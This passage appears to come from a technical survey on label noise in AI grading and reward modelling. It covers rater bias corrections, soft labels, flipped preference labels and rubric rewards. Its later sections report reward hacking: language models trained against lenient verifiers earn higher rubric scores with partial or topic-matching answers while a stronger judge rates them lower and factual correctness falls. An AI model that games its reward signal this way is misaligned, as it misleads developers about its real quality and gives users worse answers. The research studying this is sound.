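When a response has two defensible grades, a model that allows only one correct grade per response will count the other as an error, so a rater who picks between them at random will appear inconsistent.

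The damage is greatest when some raters get more ambiguous responses than others. Suppose raters choose at random between two defensible grades when a response is ambiguous, and make no other errors. A rater with 40% ambiguous responses will miss the supposedly correct grade 20% of the time, while a rater with 10% will miss it 5% of the time. If a grading program sends its hardest cases to its best raters, those raters could therefore appear to be the least reliable, and a model with consistency parameters would give their grades less weight.

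Linacre's comment on the hierarchical model, *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, proposes considering all possible ratings of a response, each with its probability of being the ideal one. This would at least preserve the uncertainty, but a probability of 0.5 for each of two grades can mean either that both are defensible or that one is correct and the model can't identify which.

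Before retraining a rater or giving their grades less weight, a team can check where the unexpected grades occur. If they are spread across one rater's work while other raters agree on the same responses, the rater is probably the cause. If many raters give unexpected grades to the same few responses, the team should first look for ambiguity in those responses or in the rubric.

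## Training on corrected, filtered or distributed labels

After estimating how its raters behave, a team has to decide what the AI grader should learn from. It can replace the raw grades with corrected scores, leave out suspicious grades, keep the full spread of grades, or train on the raw grades with a model that also represents the raters. Each strategy assumes something about the noise and can make the grader worse if the assumption is wrong.

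### Corrected scores

The most direct strategy is to estimate the quality of each response with an item response model and train on the estimate. *アノテータのバイアスを考慮した記述・論述式自動採点手法* (Okano and Uto, 2021), a Japanese paper on scoring that accounts for rater bias, tested this on 1,805 student responses to ASAP's prompt 5. ASAP does not identify its raters, so the researchers recruited 38 native English speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. About four of them graded each response on a five-level scale.

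*Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, which reused the data, reports that these raters had no training and that their individual correlations with the original ASAP scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.81.

The method has three steps:

1. An item response model estimates each response's quality, θ, from its grades and from each rater's severity, consistency and use of the scale.
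2. A neural network reads the response and learns to predict θ by minimizing squared error.
3. For a new response, the network predicts θ, and the item response model converts the prediction into the average grade that the 38 raters would give.

Okano and Uto tested whether the correction makes a grader less dependent on who graded its training data. They created ten training sets, each with one randomly chosen grade per response, trained a grader on each set, and compared the ten graders' scores for the same responses. With BERT, a pretrained language model, the typical gap between two graders (the root mean square difference) fell from 0.311 points with raw labels to 0.159 with corrected ones. QWK between the graders rose only from 0.851 to 0.876. The gap shrank for all nine scoring models tested, but QWK did not change significantly for three and fell for one, from 0.830 to 0.818.

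The two measures differ partly because the corrected scores are less spread out. If two sets of scores have the same mean and standard deviation s, and correlate at r, the typical gap between them is s√(2(1 − r)). The BERT graders' scores correlated at 0.935 with raw labels and 0.960 with corrected labels, which implies standard deviations of about 0.86 and 0.56. If the spread had not changed, the gap would have fallen only to about 0.24.

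The correction probably causes this compression. An item response model pulls the estimate of θ toward the average when a response has only one grade. Suppose the average score is 3 and a single grade has a reliability of 0.5. A response with a true score of 5 then gets raw grades that average 5 but estimates that average about 4, and the network learns to predict 4. Rescaling can undo this if every response has the same number of grades. If the numbers differ, the estimates for responses with fewer grades move further toward the average.

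A stable grader can still be inaccurate, since one that gave every response the same score would be perfectly stable. In a second test, Okano and Uto predicted the grades that individual raters had given. The correlation with the actual grades rose from 0.702 to 0.773 for BERT, while QWK did not change significantly. But only the corrected method used the identity of the rater whose grade it was predicting. Neither test shows whether the corrected grader is closer to the true scores.

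Okano and Uto (2020) ran a smaller experiment, with 37 raters, that shows how much noise ordinary training removes. QWK between two sets of raw labels was 0.409, and correction raised it to 0.454. QWK between the predictions of two networks trained on raw labels was already 0.678, and correction raised it to 0.785. Learning across many responses therefore improved the networks' stability more than correction improved the labels'. The size of the networks' gain from correction is uncertain, because a similar network in the 2021 paper improved only from 0.863 to 0.881.

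Lohmann, Junge and colleagues (2024) used a simpler form of this approach in *Neural Networks or Linguistic Features?*. They compared ways of scoring text-quality traits, using 2,291 English essays by German and Swiss students and 3,583 essays from ASAP. For the German and Swiss essays, they adjusted the trait labels for rater severity with Linacre's software. They left out centrality and consistency to keep the model simple, so if a rater gave grades too close to the middle of the scale, the adjustment would not spread them out.

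Their comparison shows that better labels cannot make up for information missing from the input. On organization, a grader that used fixed numerical summaries from a language model reached a QWK of only 0.17 to 0.19 on the German and Swiss essays, while one that used 220 linguistic features, including the number of paragraphs, reached 0.48 to 0.52 with the same labels. Because the comparison was between types of input, it does not show whether the adjustment helped.

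Correction also depends on good severity estimates. In the earlier example of a severe rater and two topics, the model learned a false gap of 0.6 points from the raw labels. If the item response model estimates the rater's severity as 0.7 points instead of the true 1 point, a gap of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 points remains. Without raters who graded both topics, the correction could even add a gap that the raw labels did not have.

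### Filtering

Filtering makes sense for labels that no rater model can repair, such as a grade a rater entered for the wrong essay. These labels are hard to find, especially when each response has only one grade.

Amorim, Cançado and Veloso (2018), in *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, used raters' comments to look for biased grades. The data were 1,840 Portuguese essays from a Brazilian national exam, each with one rater's score and a comment justifying it. A linguist compiled lists of five kinds of subjective language, including argumentative connectives such as "despite", expressions of feeling, and intensifiers such as "absolutely". Software then measured how close each comment was to each list.

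The researchers grouped essays by the difference between the human score and a scoring model's score. Within each group, they calculated the average comment profile and removed the essays whose comments were farthest from it. The table shows QWK for their best model, a small neural network.

| Training essays removed | Ordinary test essays | 50 carefully graded essays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.446 | 0.521 |
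| 10% | 0.393 | 0.544 |
| 20% | 0.393 | 0.562 |
| 30% | 0.386 | 0.571 |
| 40% | 0.384 | 0.569 |
| 50% | 0.382 | 0.560 |

Results fell on the ordinary test essays because these still had their original scores, which a grader can match more closely if it has learned the raters' biases. Results rose on the other 50 essays, which three linguists with PhD-level training had scored without a time limit, giving similar scores. A smaller training set may explain some of the fall, but not the rise.

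The evidence for the filter is still limited. Fifty essays is a small sample, and they were probably easier to grade than most because the three experts agreed on them. Amorim and colleagues also did not compare their filter with removing examples at random. An unusual comment may reflect an unusual essay, in which case the filter removes an example that the grader needs.

Confident learning, a more general filtering method, uses the AI grader's own predictions. The team trains the grader on part of the data and uses it to estimate the probability of each grade for the rest, repeating this until every response has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. For each grade, the method then sets a threshold equal to the average probability the model assigns to that grade across the responses labeled with it.

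Suppose the threshold for a 3 is 0.55. A response is labeled 4, but the model assigns a probability of 0.70 to a 3 and 0.20 to a 4. Because 0.70 exceeds the threshold, the method counts the response as a likely 3 with a wrong label. Counts of such conflicts also show which grades raters confuse most often.

The method assumes that the chance of a particular labeling error depends only on the correct grade. This assumption fails when raters reward length. If a careful rater gives an excellent short essay a 6, a model that has learned to reward length may confidently predict a 4 and flag the correct label. Removing that label would strengthen the bias, so it is better to have people regrade flagged responses than to delete them.

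Filtering by agreement introduces a different bias. Suppose 60% of raters would give a response a 3 and 40% would give it a 4, so its true score is 3.4. Two raters both give a 3 in 36% of cases and both give a 4 in 16%. If the team keeps only responses with two matching grades, the average label for responses like this one falls to 3.31. The filter removes nearly half of these difficult cases and shifts the remaining labels toward the majority view.

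Experiments outside education also give little support for training mainly on clear cases. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, assigned each yes/no item a weight based on its votes:

weight = |ln((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))|

An item with a 9–1 vote gets a weight of 1.61, while one with a 6–4 vote gets 0.34. The researchers tried giving items with higher weights more influence in training and, separately, training on only the top 30%, 50% or 70% of items by weight. They measured error with the same weights, so mistakes on clear cases counted most. Even by this favorable measure, neither approach consistently reduced error. Weighting reduced the error from 4.16% to 3.55% on photographs of injured turkeys but left it almost unchanged on toxic online comments, at 1.76% and 1.79%. On plant photographs, where a language model's confidence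 ratings replaced votes, the error rose from 10.39% to 11.08%.

### Label distributions

Instead of removing disagreement, a team can train the grader to predict it. Suppose three raters give a response a 3, a 3 and a 4, and the AI grader currently assigns probabilities of 0.1 to a 2, 0.6 to a 3 and 0.3 to a 4. For a classifier, the usual loss is cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ pₖ ln qₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the label assigned to grade k, and qₖ is the grader's probability for that grade. The choice of label determines both the loss and what the grader learns:

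| Training label | Loss | Prediction with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Majority grade, 3 | −ln 0.6 = 0.51 | 100% for a 3 |
| Soft label, ⅔ for a 3 and ⅓ for a 4 | −⅔ ln 0.6 − ⅓ ln 0.3 = 0.74 | 67% for a 3, 33% for a 4 |
| One training example per grade | (0.51 + 0.51 + 1.20) / 3 = 0.74 | 67% for a 3, 33% for a 4 |

Even a perfect prediction of the raters' disagreement has a loss of 0.64 with the soft label, while the majority label allows a loss of zero, so the soft label's larger loss does not mean that it is worse. The difference between its loss of 0.74 and the minimum of 0.64 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the prediction is from the raters' grades.

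For each response, training on a soft label gives the same average loss as training on each grade as a separate example. But with separate examples, a response with ten grades has ten times the influence of a response with one. Dividing each example's loss by the number of grades for that response removes this difference.

Training on the three separate grades instead of their average does not help a model that predicts only one number. With squared error, the model learns to predict the average, 3.33, either way.

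Soft labels can work even with two raters. If 80% of raters would give a response a 3 and the rest a 4, two raters will both give it a 3 in 64% of cases, both give it a 4 in 4%, and disagree in 32%, which produces a 50/50 label. Any one label is a poor estimate of the 80/20 split, but as with single grades, the errors average out over many similar responses. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) also uses annotators' reported confidence in their labels to try to get more information from a small number of annotators.

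In recent experiments, training on label distributions (soft labels) has consistently helped models predict disagreement. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared soft labels with majority labels on three datasets: sentence pairs that people judged for logical relationship, texts that they rated for politeness, and images that are hard to classify.

| Dataset | Votes per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, soft labels |
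|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Images | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

The lower KL divergence is partly expected, since soft-label training minimizes it directly and majority-label training discards the minority votes. Soft labels also made the models more uncertain on the items annotators disagreed on. On the sentence pairs, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak.

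The results for accuracy conflict. Accuracy improved significantly only on the sentence pairs, but *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found clear gains on ambiguous images of digits. Its experiment replaced the original labels with new majority labels, then replaced those with soft labels. The second change alone raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points for every model tested. The benefit was much smaller on ordinary digits, where people rarely disagree.

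More ambiguity may therefore mean more benefit, but this does not explain why Singh and colleagues found no gain on images they had selected partly for disagreement. The number of votes does not explain it either, since each image had 50. Accuracy is also a crude measure, because it counts only the most common vote as correct. If people split 51 to 49, a model that chooses the less common answer gets no credit. Plank noted in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* that most papers proposing methods for learning from disagreement still evaluated those methods against single labels.

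Another conflict concerns how to present the votes during training. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared soft labels with single votes that change on each pass through the data. One version cycles through each image's votes in turn, and the other picks a vote at random. They prove that random votes have the same expected loss as the soft label. The only difference is extra randomness in each training step, which is greatest for the items people disagree on most.

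With complete sets of votes, random single votes and soft labels gave almost identical results. When the researchers drew only 5 to 50 votes per image, single votes did better than soft labels, whether used at random or in turn. With ten votes, cross-entropy on the test images was 0.579 for soft labels and 0.537 for votes in turn. The gains tended to be larger for images whose sampled votes differed more from the full set, so the changing labels may keep a model from overfitting to an inaccurate soft label.

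These gains come from only five training runs per condition and are not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Soft labels also did worse with 50 sampled votes than with 25, which suggests that the results vary considerably by chance. The evidence is clearer that the votes have to keep changing, since cross-entropy rose from 0.503 to 0.669 when the researchers kept the same random vote for 50 passes. A dataset with one grade per response has no other votes to sample, although more responses can compensate.

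More elaborate methods do not seem necessary. Kang and Mussmann describe a large 2025 comparison by Kurniawan and colleagues in which soft labels and one example per vote both outperformed more complex ways of using disagreement. Prompting is a less reliable substitute for training. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) asked four open language models to reflect several perspectives on hateful, offensive and abusive language, and found that prompts with a few labeled examples often failed to capture the full range of human judgments.

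Nearly all of this evidence comes from images and short texts with unordered categories. Cross-entropy ignores the order of grades, so when the label is a 3, it penalizes a probability of 0.3 on a 1 the same as on a 4. Soft labels also record every kind of disagreement, including slips and differences in severity. If a 4 came from the most lenient rater in the pool, the grader learns that rater's leniency as if it were ambiguity.

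### Models that represent the raters

A rater-aware model trains on raw grades and accounts for which rater gave each one. One design has a shared network that reads the response and a separate output for each rater. Each grade trains the shared network and the output of the rater who gave it. This design has little data to train the outputs of raters who gave few grades. An alternative represents each rater with an embedding, a list of learned numbers that the model combines with its representation of the response.

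Zhang, Heffernan and Lan (2023), in *Modeling and Analyzing Scorer Preferences in Short-Answer Math Questions*, tested rater embeddings on answers that teachers on an online learning platform had scored from 0 to 4. Excluding teachers who had scored few responses left 118,079 answers and 203 teachers. In the original data, only 523 pairs of scores came from different teachers scoring the same answer, and agreement within those pairs was low (kappa = 0.083).

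In the simpler version of the model, the probability that teacher j gives response i a score of c is proportional to

exp(αⱼ(w_c · rᵢ + b_cⱼ))

Here rᵢ is BERT's numerical representation of the question and answer, and w_c describes which features are typical of score c. Teacher j's preference for score c is b_cⱼ, and αⱼ is the teacher's consistency. If αⱼ is 1 and a teacher's preference for a 4 rises by 0.5, the odds of a 4 against any other score increase by 65%. In the more flexible version, the preference and consistency also depend on the content of the answer.

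All the versions compared used a loss that penalizes probability on scores far from the label more heavily than on adjacent ones. Kappa with the teachers' scores was 0.617 for a model without rater information, 0.628 for one modeling fixed preferences for each teacher, and 0.641 for one modeling preferences that depended on the answer.

The researchers sorted the teachers into six groups by their fixed preferences. One group, almost half of the teachers, had little preference for any score. The other five favored 0s, favored 4s, avoided 4s, avoided 0s, or used mostly 0s and 4s. A single severity value could not represent the last group because its high and low scores partly cancel out in the average.

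These preferences may reflect differences between the teachers' students as well as the teachers' own habits. Because so few answers were scored twice, the model has to compare teachers mainly through answers with similar text. If BERT misses a difference in quality between the answers of two teachers' students, that difference may be included in the teachers' estimated preferences.

A model can also predict teachers' scores more accurately without grading better. One teacher gave the answer "idk" (I don't know) a 3. The model with fixed preferences predicted a 0, while the more flexible model predicted a 3. The 3 counted as correct because it matched the teacher's score, although the answer did not deserve it. With the teacher's preference removed, the flexible model also predicted a 0.

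A developer therefore has to choose whose standard to use when grading new students. The model can average its predictions for all known raters, which keeps their shared standard, or leave out the rater terms. Zhang and colleagues tested the model only on scores from teachers who also appeared in the training data, so their results do not show how well it would predict a new teacher's scores.

A different type of model places a confusion matrix between the grader's prediction and the label. The grader first estimates the probability qₖ that the response deserves grade k. The rater's matrix then converts this into the probability that the rater gives grade l:

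P(rater gives l) = Σ qₖ · P(rater gives l | response deserves k)

The team trains both parts together on the grades the raters gave, then removes the matrices and uses q to grade new responses. As in the Dawid–Skene model, the correct grades and the raters' errors are both unknown, but here the text of the response also helps determine the correct grade.

Suppose the grader assigns a response a probability of 0.8 of deserving a 4 and 0.2 of deserving a 3. According to a severe rater's confusion matrix, the rater gives a 3 to 60% of responses that deserve a 4 and to 95% of those that deserve a 3. The predicted probability that this rater gives a 3 is then 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.67. If the rater does give a 3, the loss is −ln 0.67 = 0.40. Without the matrix, the loss would be −ln 0.2 = 1.61, which would push the grader strongly toward the rater's severe standard.

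The matrix can represent severity, centrality and other errors that depend only on the correct grade. Because the same matrix applies to every response that deserves a 4, whatever its spelling, it cannot represent a rater's penalty for misspellings, and the network can still learn that penalty.

Training can also produce a grader whose errors are cancelled out by the matrices. For example, a network that scores every response one point too low could predict the raters' grades as well as a correct network if the matrices add the point back. To reduce this risk, teams usually start with matrices that assume raters are mostly right, and including some expert-graded responses would constrain the scale more firmly. When two grades are defensible, this model, like the Dawid–Skene model, treats one of them as an error.

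### Choosing a strategy

The right strategy depends mainly on whether the noise is random, stable within raters, or part of the response itself.

| Source of noise | Suitable strategy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Train on every grade or on averages | Filtering removes unusual but correct grades |
| Stable severity | Corrected scores or rater terms | Raters without shared or comparable responses |
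| Centrality | Rater-specific thresholds or a confusion matrix | Too few grades per rater |
| Grades for the wrong response | Flag and regrade | The grader flags correct labels that contradict its own bias |
| Several defensible grades | Soft labels or one example per grade | Severity and slips enter the distribution |
| Bias shared by all raters | New labels from outside the pool | All four strategies preserve the bias |

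Severity correction is less useful when most of the noise is random. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, analyzed five years of essays from a large examination. They estimated that rater effects changed the grade by a median of 2 points out of 50, and by at least 5 points for 10% of essays. Most of this error came from inconsistency rather than bias, so adjusting for each rater's average severity would have left most of it in place. More training responses would help an AI grader more than severity correction would, unless a particular type of response had gone to severe raters.

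When raters differ in severity and responses are ambiguous, a team can correct the distribution of grades instead of a single score. In the earlier item response example, a rater with a severity of 1 gave one response a 2 and a 3, and the model estimated its quality as θ = 1. If two such raters had each given one of those grades on a single criterion, the raw soft label would be half 2 and half 3. If half the pool is that severe and the other half has average severity, the model predicts that 3.5% of all raters would give the response a 1, 32.5% a 2, 50.5% a 3 and 13.5% a 4. These shares can serve as a soft label that doesn't depend on which two raters graded the response.

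This works only if the raters share one idea of quality. If half the raters would give a response a 2 and the other half a 4 because they value different things, a model with a single θ will usually predict many 3s. The raw grades, or separate estimates for each group of raters, represent that disagreement better.

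## Noise in preference labels and rubric rewards

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, so each label records only which of two responses a person preferred. A newer approach checks each response against a list of yes/no criteria and uses the total as the reward. With either kind of reward, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, so if an error consistently raises the score of some kind of response, the language model learns to write more of that kind.

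### Flipped labels and the corrected loss

The standard model of comparisons, Bradley–Terry, gives each response a reward r. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

P = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

A reward gap of 2 in favor of response A gives a probability P = 0.88 that A is preferred. If each label is flipped with probability e, the share of labels that favor A becomes (1 − e)P + e(1 − P). With e = 0.25, this share is 0.69, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.80. However much better A is, its share cannot exceed 0.75, so the learned gap cannot exceed ln 3 = 1.10. The two responses stay in the same order, but a true gap of 4 becomes 1.05, only 0.25 more than the gap learned from a true gap of 2.

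Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a loss that removes this bias. They developed it for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it also works for reward models. Let L(given) be −ln of the probability that the model assigns to the order in the label, and L(reverse) the same for the opposite order. Then

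corrected loss = [(1 − e) · L(given) − e · L(reverse)] / (1 − 2e)

At e = 0.25, the weights are 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 and −0.25/0.5 = −0.5. Suppose A is the better response and the model gives it a probability of 0.8. The ordinary loss is 0.22 for a correct label and 1.61 for a flipped one. The corrected loss is 1.5 × 0.22 − 0.5 × 1.61 = −0.47 for a correct label and 1.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.22 = 2.30 for a flipped one. Three quarters of the labels are correct, so the average corrected loss is 0.75 × (−0.47) + 0.25 × 2.30 = 0.22, the same loss that clean labels would give.

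The correction makes individual losses more variable. In this example, the difference between the two possible losses doubles from 1.39 to 2.77, and in general it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e). Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their bound on the trained model's error grows by the same factor. Matching the noise-free bound therefore takes 4 times as many comparisons at e = 0.25, 25 times as many at 0.40 and 100 times as many at 0.45. At e = 0.5 the labels contain no information about which response is better, and the correction is undefined.

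The developer also has to know e or tune it on held-out data. Suppose 90% of labels favor A and the developer assumes e = 0.25. The corrected target is then (0.90 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.3. No probability can exceed 1, so training widens the reward gap without limit.

### When the minority is not mistaken

The corrected loss treats every minority vote as a possible error. Suppose 75% of people prefer a detailed answer, 25% prefer a short one, and nobody makes a mistake. With e = 0.25, the corrected target is (0.75 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1, so the model is trained as if everyone preferred the detailed answer.

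*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from factors such as underspecified requests and response style. A request for "a poem about autumn" doesn't specify a length or a mood, so two careful raters can want different poems. The paper also found that standard reward models fail to account for these differences. A Bradley–Terry model learns a reward gap of zero between two responses both when raters are indifferent and when half strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other.

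Some newer methods, such as the one in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), let the flip probability vary between comparisons. This is more realistic than using a single e for every comparison. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement. But a high estimated flip probability does not show whether raters were careless or wanted different things.

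### How often people agree

Recent papers report low agreement rates for preference comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. *AttuneBench* (2026) had three people compare responses in emotional conversations. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat a total of 75 comparisons after three days. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites an agreement rate between researchers and annotators for a widely used Anthropic dataset of helpful and harmless responses.

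If two raters each independently flip a shared true preference with probability e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Solving for e gives the last column of the table.

| Comparison | Agreement | e if every disagreement is error |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports, different experts | 71.4% | 0.17 |
| Chatbot responses, same person three days later | 68.0% | 0.20 |
| Anthropic dataset, researchers and annotators | 63% | 0.25 |
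| Emotional conversations, different raters | 57.6% | 0.31 |

These values of e are too high wherever people have different but stable preferences. The second row is the best evidence of instability, because the same people disagreed with themselves on almost a third of comparisons. When they had first called one response slightly better, they preferred it again 17 times out of 29. The researchers therefore tested models only on comparisons in which one response was "much better". Ten people are a small sample, though, and a person's wishes can change in three days.

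Subject matter also affects agreement. For the research reports, kappa was 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts.

Wu found that people are often not strongly attached to their choices. Fifty participants chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained each choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised specific details of the rejected response. The experimenter made the swaps after the choice, so the 91% is not an error rate for ordinary labels. But the result suggests that asking raters to justify their labels would miss many recording errors.

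### What flipped labels do to trained models

Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the Anthropic dataset after flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average reward gap between better and worse responses, and flipping 33% halved the larger model's. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the better response the higher reward, by only 0.9 percentage points. The Bradley–Terry calculation predicts this, because random flips shrink the reward gaps between responses long before they reverse their order.

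*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similarly small effect on accuracy. Randomly corrupting 25% of the labels lowered a reward model's average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 0.843 to 0.804. With entirely random labels, accuracy was 0.532, close to chance.

Which pairs were flipped mattered more than how many. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, both models lost nearly all their signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left the signal mostly intact. This is worrying because people are least consistent on close pairs. However, the experiment flipped every close pair, whereas raters who cannot tell two responses apart would flip only about half of them.

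Wu tested the effect on a language model's output by having each reward model choose the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, then scoring the choice with the reward model trained on unflipped labels. The reward model trained with half its labels flipped did no better than a random choice. Its own scores still rose as it chose from more candidates, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the responses were steadily improving. Its scores also had a correlation of 0.39 with response length, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on unflipped labels.

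Training methods can reduce the damage from noisy labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives some weight to the reverse of each label, and more when the label seems unreliable. Even when 10%, 20% and 30% of the method's training labels were flipped, evaluators preferred its responses in 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of comparisons with ordinary DPO trained without added flips. The rise is probably chance, since more wrong labels cannot have made the method better. Its advantage over DPO trained without added flips suggests that the original labels already contained errors, or that the method helps for another reason, such as preventing overconfidence. Between 26% and 51% of the weight on reversed labels fell on pairs the researchers had flipped, about twice what chance would produce.

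### Rubric rewards and double counting

A rubric reward replaces the comparison with a checklist:

R = (w₁v₁ + … + w_K v_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k. The verdict v_k is 1 if an LLM judge, usually called the verifier in this setting, decides that the response meets the criterion, and 0 otherwise. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), defines a rubric partly by its division into mutually independent units, but many rubrics do not meet that definition.

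Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has five equally weighted criteria. Three of them check for nearly the same thing: whether the answer recommends emergency care, tells the user to call an ambulance, and treats the symptoms as urgent. If the verifier misreads the one sentence that covers all three, the reward changes by 0.6, while an error on either of the other two criteria changes it by 0.2. If the verifier has a 10% chance of misjudging that sentence and a 10% chance of misjudging each of the other two criteria, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.20, compared with 0.13 for five independent criteria. The rubric is about as noisy as one with 2.3 independent criteria.

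Double counting distorts the reward even when every verdict is correct. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers about longer opening hours. One explains both benefits and drawbacks. The other is less informative but scores higher, because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

Automatically written rubrics can overlap almost completely. *ARCO* (2026), which trains AI agents with generated rubrics, shows one with seven identical criteria and another with seven different wordings of the same theme. These examples don't show how often such overlap occurs. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* that 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts gave more weight to less essential criteria. A language model playing five personas judged what was essential, so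 this result needs checking with real experts.

Repeated criteria can be informative, however. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a language model write criteria from several roles and removes only exact duplicates, because agreement between roles may signal importance. A rubric's author can keep that information by merging the repeated criteria into one with a higher weight. Correlated verdicts alone do not justify merging, because the criteria may measure distinct qualities that tend to occur together (true halo).

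### Verifier errors during training

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared verifiers with the majority vote of three stronger language models. The table gives errors as a percentage of all verdicts.

| Verifier | Medical: wrongly accepted | Medical: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly accepted | Science: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
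| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

AI graders err much more often on difficult criteria. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected criteria on which several judges repeatedly disagreed. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 56% on these criteria and 84% on an easier set, where 50% is the score expected from guessing. The best model, o3, reached 85%, but it had helped to set the reference labels.

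Wrong acceptances are the greater danger in training because they reward the language model for responses that do not meet the criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and examined the criteria that the verifier newly marked as met at each stage. The share of these that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. An error rate measured before training can therefore greatly underestimate wrong acceptances later in training.

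The wrongly accepted responses usually met only part of a criterion, matched only its general topic, or implied something the criterion required them to state. Raters A and B disagreed over "he has less energy" in the biology example because of this last problem.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two graders' scores for an 8-billion-parameter model during training, using HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The training verifier's score kept rising, to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31% after 240 training steps and then fell. A constant bias in the verifier could not explain why the scores moved in opposite directions.

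### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A better verifier does not fully solve the problem. In the medical experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud and colleagues asked three strong models to compare answers from before and after training. The models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight went to criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to criteria that penalized errors or unwanted content.

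Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that these missing penalties are the cause. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the problem to adding up the points, which lets a response make up for a missed emergency referral with easy points for minor advice. Its experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter model and used an LLM judge to score coverage and appropriateness on medical questions. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each question, and appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria about whether the answer gets the key decision right for the user.

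| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, judged as a whole | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The grouped reward gives credit only if a response meets every criterion in a group. When the list is judged as a whole, the verifier reads all the criteria and gives one score. Either change recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing the wording of the criteria, so adding up scores for individual criteria is clearly part of the cause. The failure clauses name conditions that void a whole group, such as delaying urgent care. They added about 2 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

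Every trained model remained far below the original model on appropriateness, so neither explanation is complete. Results also depended on the subject. In science, grouping the original criteria or judging them as a whole recovered at most 3.2 points, while rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

Grouping stops easy criteria from compensating for an important one, but it does not remove double counting, because this method sets a group's weight to the sum of its criteria's weights. If the three chest-pain criteria form a group, one wrong verdict still changes the reward by 0.6. To remove the double counting, the developer would also have to lower the group's weight.

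### Reweighting and dropping overlapping criteria

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weights of correlated criteria by making the weights proportional to Σ^(−1/2)·1, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's verdicts and 1 is a vector of ones. If the three overlapping criteria have equal variances and correlate at 0.8 with one another but not with the other two, their combined weight falls from 60% to 48%. As the correlation approaches 1, it falls only to 46%, whereas a single criterion replacing all three would get 33%.

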